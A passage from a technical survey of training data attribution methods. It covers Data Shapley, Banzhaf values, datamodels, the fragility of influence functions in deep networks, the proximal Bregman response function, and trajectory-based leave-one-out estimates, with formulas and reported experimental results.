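Step 3 relies on diminishing returns. Examples added late in an order usually change performance by less than the measurement error of a finite test set. Ghorbani and Zou estimated that error by resampling the test set and used it to set the tolerance. On synthetic data sets of 4 to 14 examples, where they could also calculate exact values, the estimated and exact values had a Pearson correlation between 0.984 and 0.995. In larger tests, values computed from only the first quarter of each order had a rank correlation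 of around 0.8 with the untruncated values.

The number of orders remains a problem. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, cite a bound by which $\frac{r^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$ orders are enough to ensure that, with probability $1-\delta$, no value is off by more than $\epsilon$. Here $r$ is the width of the range of possible marginal contributions, which is 2 for accuracy because adding an example could in principle change it by anywhere from $-1$ to $1$. For 1,000 examples, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the bound is about 212,000 orders, or 212 million trained models before truncation. This is the worst case, and Ghorbani and Zou stop much earlier. But an error of one point would also be too large for most purposes, because if 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 40 points, their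 average value is only 0.04 points.

Gradient Shapley, their faster method, replaces each retraining with a single gradient step. It starts from random parameters, takes one step on each example in shuffled order, and credits that example with the resulting change in performance. Because the model trains on each example only once, the learning rate has to be larger than usual. The method's estimates had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with those from truncated Monte Carlo for logistic regression on 1,000 synthetic examples, and 0.80 to 0.88 for a small neural network. On images of clothing and flowers, the correlations were only 0.62 and 0.57.

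In their main tests, Ghorbani and Zou flipped some training labels and inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. They did this with a naive Bayes spam filter (600 of 3,000 labels wrong), a logistic regression on flower images and a small convolutional network on clothing images (100 of 1,000 wrong in each). Data Shapley found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections in all three. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the logistic regression and about as badly as random inspection on the other two.

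Ghorbani and Zou also used Data Shapley values to adapt a model to a new kind of data. They trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 images from a web search and valued each image by its contribution to accuracy on expert-labelled medical images. Deleting the images with negative values and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised accuracy on other expert-labelled images from 29.6% to 37.8%. The same procedure raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5% on a test set balanced by sex and skin colour. In both cases, calculating the values required labelled images from the target data. Those images could have been used for training instead, so the comparison with the original model probably overstates the method's benefit.

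### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

For one type of model, Jia and colleagues found that exact Shapley values require hardly more than sorting. A $K$-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test example by looking at the $K$ training examples most similar to it. They define its performance on a test example as the number of these neighbours with the correct label, divided by $K$. Number the $n$ training examples from nearest to farthest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the correct label and 0 if not. Then

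$$\phi_n=\frac{c_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The derivation compares examples $i$ and $i+1$. Replacing $i+1$ with $i$ in a training subset can affect performance only if the subset contains fewer than $K$ of the $i-1$ closer examples, since otherwise neither is among the nearest $K$. Performance then changes by $(c_i-c_{i+1})/K$. In a random order, example $i$ is equally likely to take any position among the $i$ nearest, so fewer than $K$ closer examples precede it with probability $\min(K,i)/i$.

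With $K=1$ and three training examples, of which only the nearest and the farthest have the correct label, the recursion gives $\phi_3=\frac13$, then $\phi_2=\frac13-\frac12=-\frac16$, then $\phi_1=-\frac16+1=\frac56$. The three values add up to 1, the performance with all three examples. The middle example has a negative value because it produces a wrong answer whenever the nearest one is missing.

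Sorting $n$ examples takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations per test example. Jia and colleagues ran the method on up to 10 million training examples and found it up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo sampling. If nearer neighbours get more weight, their exact method takes on the order of $n^K$ operations. According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), the unweighted version quickly became popular for its speed. However, it divides performance by $K$ even when the subset has fewer than $K$ examples. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) proposed a more natural performance measure that needs no more computation and detects wrong labels better on most data sets.

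### Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight. Kwon and Zou argue that this adds noise, because adding one example to a large subset barely changes the trained model. In data sets of 200 examples with 10% of the labels flipped, correct and mislabelled examples made clearly different contributions to small subsets, but indistinguishable contributions to subsets of more than about 150 examples.

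Dropping the efficiency axiom allows other weights. If $\Delta_j(i)$ is the average marginal contribution of example $i$ to subsets of size $j-1$, every semivalue has the form

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde w_j\,\Delta_j(i),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^n\tilde w_j=n .$$

Data Shapley sets every $\tilde w_j$ to 1, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on $j=n$. Beta Shapley takes the weights from a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters. Beta(1,1) gives Data Shapley, and Beta(16,1) puts most of the weight on small subsets. In the three-example game, Beta(16,1) gives A and B 18.9 points each, so the values no longer add up to 22.

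Kwon and Zou compared the methods on 15 data sets with logistic regression. In one task, they used each method to find flipped labels and scored it by F1, which combines the share of flipped labels found with the share of flagged examples that were flipped. In the other, they trained on a quarter of the data, drawing examples with higher values more often.

| Method | F1 score for wrong labels | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
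|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | 0.409 | 0.735 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | 0.722 |

The choice of weights matters less than avoiding leave-one-out, which did worse than random selection. In a third task, which was to remove the least valuable examples one at a time from the full set, Data Shapley did slightly better than Beta(16,1).

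Logistic regression is a convenient test case because it can be trained without randomness. Neural networks give different results with each random seed, and Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, found that this noise can overwhelm the values. They estimated the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the randomness in training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley, so the rankings were close to random. It was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, an older rule from the study of voting:

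$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. Since most subsets contain about half the data, the Banzhaf value mainly measures contributions to training sets of about half the full size. In the three-example game, it gives the same values as Shapley.

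Wang and Jia support this choice with a worst-case argument. Suppose example $i$ beats example $j$ by at least $\tau$ on average at every subset size, and an adversary adds errors to the performance scores to reverse their ranking. The adversary would put the errors into the subsets with the greatest weight, so the best defence is to weight all subsets equally. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest total error of any semivalue, $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$, compared with $\tau$ for leave-one-out. The total is a root sum of squares over $2^n$ subsets, so it amounts to an error of $\tau/2$ in each score. The theorem does not show that the Banzhaf value is best for the noise that SGD produces, which is not adversarial.

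The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. One trains models on random subsets that include each example with probability 1/2. The estimate for $i$ is the average performance of the models trained with $i$ minus the average of those trained without it. Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, so this method needs fewer models, by a factor of $n$, than sampling marginal contributions separately. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue has an estimator of this simple form.

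The Banzhaf value's practical advantage over Data Shapley was mixed. Weighting examples by their Banzhaf values gave neural networks the best or equal best accuracy on 11 of 13 data sets. In detecting wrong labels, the Banzhaf value beat Data Shapley on eight data sets, tied on one and lost on four. Some losses were large, such as an F1 score of 0.47 against 0.65 on fraud detection, and its average F1 score over all 13 was slightly lower, at 0.33 against 0.35.

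### Datamodels as regression

The same collection of retrained models can serve as data for a regression, which is how Ilyas, Park and colleagues obtained the linear predictor of a network's output in *Datamodels*. They fit a separate one for each query. If $\mathbf 1_{S_k}$ has a 1 for each example in subset $S_k$ and a 0 for each of the others, and $f(S_k)$ is the output after training on that subset, the weights are

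$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\big(w^\top\mathbf 1_{S_k}-f(S_k)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

with a constant term left out for brevity. The output is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for a given query. It makes a large difference: without it, a regression on 300,000 trained models predicted new outputs less accurately than one on 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

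If each example is in a subset with probability one half, independently of the others, a datamodel fitted by unpenalised regression to enough models gives each example a weight equal to its Banzhaf value. In the three-example game, the best linear fit predicts an accuracy of 54.5% with no data, 65.5% with A alone and 76.5% with A and B. These predictions differ from the true figures of 50%, 70% and 72% because a linear function cannot represent the overlap between near-duplicates.

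Such errors mattered less than one might expect with tens of thousands of images. Ilyas, Park and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images that various methods had selected as relevant to a query, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images, although the regression had been fitted only to random subsets. They then used datamodels to find small sets of training images whose removal would make a network misclassify a given test image. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best competing method would have required removing over 600. Retraining confirmed the misclassification in more than 90% of cases.

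### Cost and the choice of performance measure

As *DsDm* (2024) notes, this kind of regression recovers the best linear datamodel if it has enough data, but collecting the data takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 results above required 300,000 networks, each trained on half of the images. Each network took 17 seconds to train, so the whole set took about a week on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Nobody can retrain a large language model that often, which is why later work computes Shapley values within a single training run. Valuing groups instead of individual examples also reduces the amount of retraining. Ghorbani and Zou divided 60,000 hospital records into 146 demographic groups and needed values only for those groups.

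All of these values also depend on the model and on the performance measure. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten kinds of cancer, using three types of model. The average rank correlation between the centres' values was 0.52 for logistic regression and random forests, but only 0.32 for logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Fast nearest-neighbour values may therefore be a poor substitute for those of another model. (Values can even differ between the same network trained with SGD and with Adam.)

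Data can have a negative value without being faulty. Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham's data the ages of patients with and without the diagnosis did not differ significantly.

### Choosing training data

Building a small training set from the examples with the highest Shapley values has given inconsistent results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Suppose three hospitals each hold data on a different one of three equally common diseases, and a model diagnoses a disease correctly only if it has trained on it. Each hospital then has a Shapley value of 1/3. If hospitals 1 and 2 instead both hold data on the same two diseases, and hospital 3 holds data on the third, all three values are still 1/3. In the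 first case, any two hospitals are equally good. In the second, hospitals 1 and 3 together give an accuracy of 100%, while 1 and 2 give only 67%, but the Shapley values don't show which pair is better.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version. For any two subsets and any list of Shapley values, some performance function with those values makes the first subset at least as good as the second, and another makes the second better. Without more information about the function, choosing between subsets by their Shapley values is not guaranteed to beat a coin toss. However, the theorem covers every conceivable performance function, and real learning algorithms produce only some of them.

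In experiments by Wang and colleagues with logistic regression on clean data, choosing the examples with the highest values was only marginally better than the average random subset, and sometimes worse. After they flipped many labels, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. Mislabelled examples are worse than clean ones in almost any subset, so one number per example is enough to separate them. Wang and colleagues also prove that the examples with the highest values form the best subset of every size if performance is an increasing function of a sum of fixed weights, one per example. The second hospital case breaks this condition, since hospital 1 is more useful than hospital 3 when each is used on its own, but less useful when each is combined with hospital 2.

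Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, relate the problem to curvature, which measures how much an example's contribution shrinks as the rest of the data are added. Curvature is zero if contributions never shrink, and selection by Shapley value works well when it is small. In the three-example game, A and B each add 20 points when added first and 2 when added last, so the curvature is 0.9.

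Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, put the blame on averaging over the validation set. Two examples can have the same average value while one helps with cats and the other with dogs. Their remedy, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(v)$ for each validation example $v$ and chooses the set $M$ that maximises

$$\sum_v-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v)\Big).$$

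The exponential gives less weight to further help with a validation example that the chosen data already support well, so a near-duplicate adds little. A greedy search adds one training example at a time. This takes little extra computation, because computing ordinary Shapley values from validation accuracy already produces the result for each validation example. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took 53 seconds once the values were known. In tests on logistic regression and on fine-tuning BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, NASH beat both random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size. It also improved selection by Banzhaf values, which on their own had the same weakness.

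## Why influence functions failed in deep networks and what they measure, 2020 to 2025

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the results of retraining a neural network, but that network had only 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of test on larger networks and usually found much weaker agreement. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to the formula estimating a different quantity from the one retraining measures.

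### Tests on larger networks

Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a data set of measurements from 150 flowers, because networks trained on it are small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they removed influential training examples one at a time, resumed training from the original parameters, and compared the change in loss with the influence-function estimate. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the parameter changes predicted by the formula were far from the true ones.

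Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers lowered it too and raised the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, so Basu and colleagues attributed part of the drop to sharper curvature. In one deeper network, increasing weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact inverse with the stochastic series made only a small difference, so on this data set the solver was not the main problem.

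They then tested networks ranging from Koh and Liang's small one to the 50-layer ResNet-50 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives Spearman correlations for the 40 training images estimated to have the most influence on the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
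| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Agreement fell as the networks got deeper, at least with weight decay. Weight decay raised the correlation for every network on MNIST but lowered it for three of the five on CIFAR-10. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removals, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. For a test image with a median loss, the correlations were mostly lower. With weight decay, they were 0.29 for LeNet on MNIST and 0.09 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

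In the small convolutional network, the estimates were also much less accurate for training images at the 30th percentile of influence than for the top 100. Even for the top 100, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the retraining was itself unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image.

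### Doubts about the retraining check

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspected that the method of checking was at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. The earlier paper had reported no statistical tests. The new result does not show that width and depth have no effect, and the two experiments differed. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer, and they removed the examples with the highest loss rather than the most influential ones. Their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed with the earlier ones. Influence functions did well on a small fully connected network and badly on larger networks.

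They made two objections to the check itself. One is that Spearman's correlation doesn't show how closely the estimates match the true changes. It was about 0.85 for both an Iris network, whose estimates were close, and an MNIST network, whose estimates were not. This is a fair warning about magnitudes, but it doesn't explain correlations near zero.

The other objection is to resuming training from the original parameters. After an example was removed, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. The formula assumes that the network stays near that minimum. Removing one example also changes the objective far less in a large data set, since each example has a weight of 1/150 on Iris and 1/60,000 on MNIST. Epifano and colleagues could not say at what size the check stops working, and they concluded that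 the fragility of influence functions remains unproven.

### Five sources of the gap

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the disagreement arises. They went from retraining to the influence estimate in steps, changing one thing at a time:

1. Retrain without the example from the original random starting point (a cold start).
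2. Start from the trained parameters instead (a warm start).
3. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
4. Replace the training loss with a similar objective for which the trained parameters are already optimal.
5. Replace the model and the loss with local approximations, so that the minimum has a formula.
6. Compute that formula approximately with LiSSA, the stochastic series.

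The differences between neighbouring steps are the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearisation error and the solver error.

The warm-start gap exists because a network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and gradient descent tends to reach one near its starting point. The proximity gap comes from damping, which adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. This has the same effect as adding $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ to the objective, where $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because retraining then also includes progress that the model would have made with the full data.

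For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time and measured how far each step moved the network's outputs on the training data. The averages below can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the outputs have different scales.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
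| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For the neural networks, nearly all the disagreement comes from the first three columns. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" rather than "errors" because each is the difference between the exact answers to two different questions. The large warm-start gaps conflict with an earlier check by Basu and colleagues, which found that cold and warm starts gave similar parameters and correlations.

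The sizes of the five parts depend on the training setup. In a network trained on a tenth of MNIST, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced every part. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and depth made no clear difference. Stronger damping reduced the last two errors but increased the proximity gap.

The correlations for changes in test loss show the same pattern. Across five networks trained on MNIST digits, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and cold-start retraining was between −0.08 and 0.12. With warm-start retraining, it was between −0.51 and 0.58. With the result of step 4, it was between 0.52 and 0.99, and the Pearson correlation was at least 0.81. Correlations from twenty removals are noisy, but the noise is too small to explain that difference.

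A simpler correction supports the same diagnosis. Bae and colleagues continued training the model twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and took the difference, which cancelled most of the effect of longer training. On four data sets, this raised the Spearman correlations with influence estimates from a range of −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary warm-start retraining to a range of 0.52 to 0.75.

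### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues call the solution of step 4 the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the model's output on training example $i$, and let $L_i(y)$ be the loss on that example when the output is $y$. After the removal of $z$, the PBRF is

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta^s)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

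$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old output $y^s$. It is zero when the output has not changed and never negative if the loss is convex in the output. For the squared loss $\frac12(y-t)^2$, it equals $\frac12(y-y^s)^2$, so the model's old prediction replaces the true label $t$. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones.

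The second term removes $z$ by rewarding a higher loss on it. The third keeps the parameters near their old values. Optimising the objective shows how the trained model would change if its loss on $z$ were raised while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible.

To see why the influence formula estimates this, replace the $\frac1n$ in front of $\ell(z;\theta)$ with a variable weight $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ the other two terms are both zero at $\theta^s$ and cannot be negative, so $\theta^s$ is the minimum even if training stopped early. The gradient of the first term is

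$$\frac1n\sum_i J_i(\theta)^\top\big[\nabla L_i(f_i(\theta))-\nabla L_i(f_i(\theta^s))\big],$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Differentiating again gives one part that contains the second derivatives of the network and one that does not. The first part is multiplied by the bracket, which is zero at $\theta^s$. What remains is the Gauss-Newton matrix,

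$$G=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top C_i J_i ,$$

where $C_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero and differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, as in the original derivation, gives $(G+\lambda I)\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s)$. For $\epsilon=\frac1n$, the estimated change is therefore

$$\theta-\theta^s\approx\frac1n\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^s).$$

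This is the damped influence estimate that most work on neural networks uses. The derivation does not require a converged model or a convex training loss.

The same formula approximates the leave-one-out effect only if the assumptions of the original derivation hold, the damping is negligible and the Hessian of the training loss is close to $G$. The Hessian and $G$ differ by a sum of the second derivatives of the network's outputs, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output, so they are nearly equal if the network fits every training example almost perfectly.

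To see the effect of early stopping, suppose training on the data set 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops at $\theta=3$, before reaching the mean of 4. Retraining without the 10 gives 2, a change of $-1$ from the stopped model. Further training on all four numbers would raise $\theta$ to 4, a change of $+1$, so the effect of removing the 10 is $-2$. With no damping, the influence estimate is $\frac14(3-10)=-1.75$, much closer to $-2$ than to $-1$. The exact PBRF is $\frac23$, a change of about $-2.33$ from the stopped model. The gap between this change and the influence estimate is linearisation error, which is large here because the removed example is a quarter of the data.

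### When the replacement question is useful

Some uses of attribution do not depend on what retraining would do. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST images and ranked the images by the PBRF's estimate of self-influence. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions, which approximate the PBRF with less computation, also did far better than random inspection. The PBRF also gives researchers a fixed target for comparing algorithms. If they compare against retraining instead, noise in the retraining can make a better solver seem worse.

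The PBRF is the wrong target for someone who wants to know what a model would have done without certain data. It describes a small edit to one existing model, whereas a model retrained from scratch without those data might learn the same thing from other examples. The high correlations are also less surprising given that the PBRF's objective was built so that its first-order approximation would be the damped formula. They show that this approximation is accurate, but they are little evidence that the answer is useful.

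Damping also has a different meaning in the PBRF, where $\lambda$ is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated. Two people who use different values are therefore asking about different edits, and the theory does not determine which value is right.

Influence functions fail to match leave-one-out retraining, but they do much better on the linear datamodeling score, especially with an accurate inverse Hessian. This score measures larger effects because it is based on removing many examples at once.

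### More accurate inverse-Hessian products

The stochastic series can take thousands of steps per query, and stopping it early changes the result. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ is roughly equivalent to adding $\frac{1}{\alpha J}$ to the damping. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the extra damping is 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 used in many of the experiments above.

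The main alternative is EK-FAC, which replaces the Gauss-Newton matrix with one that is easy to invert. It is fast, but more computation does not make it more accurate. ASTRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines the two. It looks for the vector $u$ that satisfies $(G+\lambda I)u=\nabla\ell(q;\theta^s)$ by repeating

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,u_k-\nabla\ell(q;\theta^s)\big],$$

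where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde\lambda$ is its own damping, and $\tilde G_k$ is an estimate of $G$ from a random minibatch. The bracket is the remaining error. Multiplying it by the approximate inverse lets the method take large steps in directions of low curvature, where the ordinary series is slowest. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$ and equal damping, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve it. The method usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

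Wang and colleagues measured linear datamodeling scores on tabular, image and text data, using 100 random halves of each training set. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. It scored around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging the estimates from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging. EK-FAC probably scored low on this network because it makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers.

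These gains are surprising given the tiny solver errors that Bae and colleagues measured. The errors may have been so small partly because they ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and repeated it five times, which takes more compute than many users have. They also measured error by the change in outputs on the training data, and those outputs hardly change in low-curvature directions. An error in those directions could go unnoticed and still alter the ranking of examples for a query. Wang and colleagues found that dropping the low-curvature part of the solution substantially lowered the scores for two image classifiers. Strong damping suppresses the same directions, so it can worsen the attribution even as it makes the calculation more stable.

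Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, examined which of EK-FAC's simplifications does the most harm. The approximation has three layers. The first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second ignores interactions between different layers of the network, which leaves one block per layer. The third, K-FAC, simplifies each block. An example's gradient for a layer is the product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $s$ at its outputs, and K-FAC assumes that these are statistically independent:

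$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[ss^\top\big].$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each.

The assumption can distort the curvature. Suppose $a$ and $s$ are single numbers that are both 1 for half of the examples and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature is $\frac12$, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets $\frac14$, so its undamped inverse is twice as large as it should be. EK-FAC instead measures the average squared gradient along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors, which here gives the correct $\frac12$. Because it keeps those eigenvectors, it cannot correct errors in their directions.

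Hong and colleagues compared these approximations on networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, varying the length of training, the depth and the width. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the loss in quality. A more accurate inverse might not have helped, since the quantity it is used to compute could have been irrelevant. However, the networks were tiny and had no convolutional layers.

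### Groups whose effects do not add up

Removing many examples at once adds an error that would remain even if the inverse were exact. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error is negligible for one example but rises sharply as the removed share of the data grows. Basu and colleagues had already found that influence estimates for groups correlated poorly with retraining, at 0.01 to 0.21 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a data set of images in 100 classes.

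The first-order estimate for a group is always the sum of its members' estimates. As Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out, a total near zero can mean that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. Their correction takes into account that removing examples also removes their curvature. For a group $A$, it chooses the parameter change $\delta$ that minimises

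$$\frac12\,\delta^\top\Big(G+\lambda I-\frac1n\sum_{i\in A}J_i^\top C_iJ_i\Big)\delta-\frac1n\sum_{i\in A}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^s)^\top\delta .$$

If the removed examples were the only ones constraining some direction, only the damping would remain in that direction, and the simple sum could be far too small.

Minimising over all $\delta$ would give the group Newton step, with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, but would require solving a new large system for every group. Choi and colleagues instead split the group into two clusters with similar gradients, compute the ordinary influence estimate for each, and use the objective to choose a weight for each estimate, which leaves only two unknowns. The clusters often affect the model quite differently. In one group of MNIST images, they had opposite effects on the loss for several digits.

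They tested the method on three models with 100 random groups each, measuring accuracy by $R^2$, which penalises errors of scale as well as of order. Adjusting the whole group's estimate by a single factor already improved on the ordinary sum. Using two factors raised the median $R^2$ further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 with 1% removed. On MNIST, with 10% removed, the median was already 0.993 and rose to 0.995. However, they compared the estimates with the PBRF rather than with retrained models, so these figures do not show that the correction predicts retraining any better.

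A wide spread of influence scores within a group can also be a sign that their simple sum is unreliable. Choi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the variance of the members' scores and the squared error of the sum. For groups of 1% of the data, the median correlation was 0.87 for the logistic regression, 0.70 for the MNIST network and 0.53 for the ResNet-9. For groups of half the data, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.15.

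## Following an example through the training run, 2019 to 2025

An influence function uses only the final model, so it gives two identical documents the same score even if one was used at the start of training and the other at the end. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but large models are often trained on each document only once and never reach one. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, avoided both problems by asking what would happen if the same training run were repeated without one example.

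### Hara and colleagues' estimate

Suppose a run of $T$ steps used example $z$ at step $s$. In the counterfactual run, the initial parameters, the minibatches and the learning rates stay the same, but the update at step $s$ omits $z$'s gradient. The sum of the other gradients is still divided by the original batch size, so nothing takes the example's place. If $\theta'_T$ are the final parameters of this second run, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is

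$$\ell(q;\theta'_T)-\ell(q;\theta_T).$$

Hara and colleagues removed the example from every step that used it, which is the same as removing it from one step when training makes a single pass through the data. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by removing the example from one step only, so the same example can have a different effect in each epoch.

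To estimate the effect, let $\delta_t=\theta'_t-\theta_t$ be the gap between the two runs. Right after step $s$ it equals the missing part of the update:

$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

From then on both runs use the same minibatches, but their gradients differ because their parameters differ. If the gap is small, the difference in gradients is about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on minibatch $B_t$. Each later SGD step therefore changes the gap to

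$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\delta_t-\eta_tH_t\delta_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t ,$$

and after the last step it is

$$\delta_T\approx(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

Multiplying the estimated change in the final parameters by the query's gradient at $\theta_T$ gives the estimated change in the query's loss. If training uses the example several times, Hara and colleagues add up the estimates for each use.

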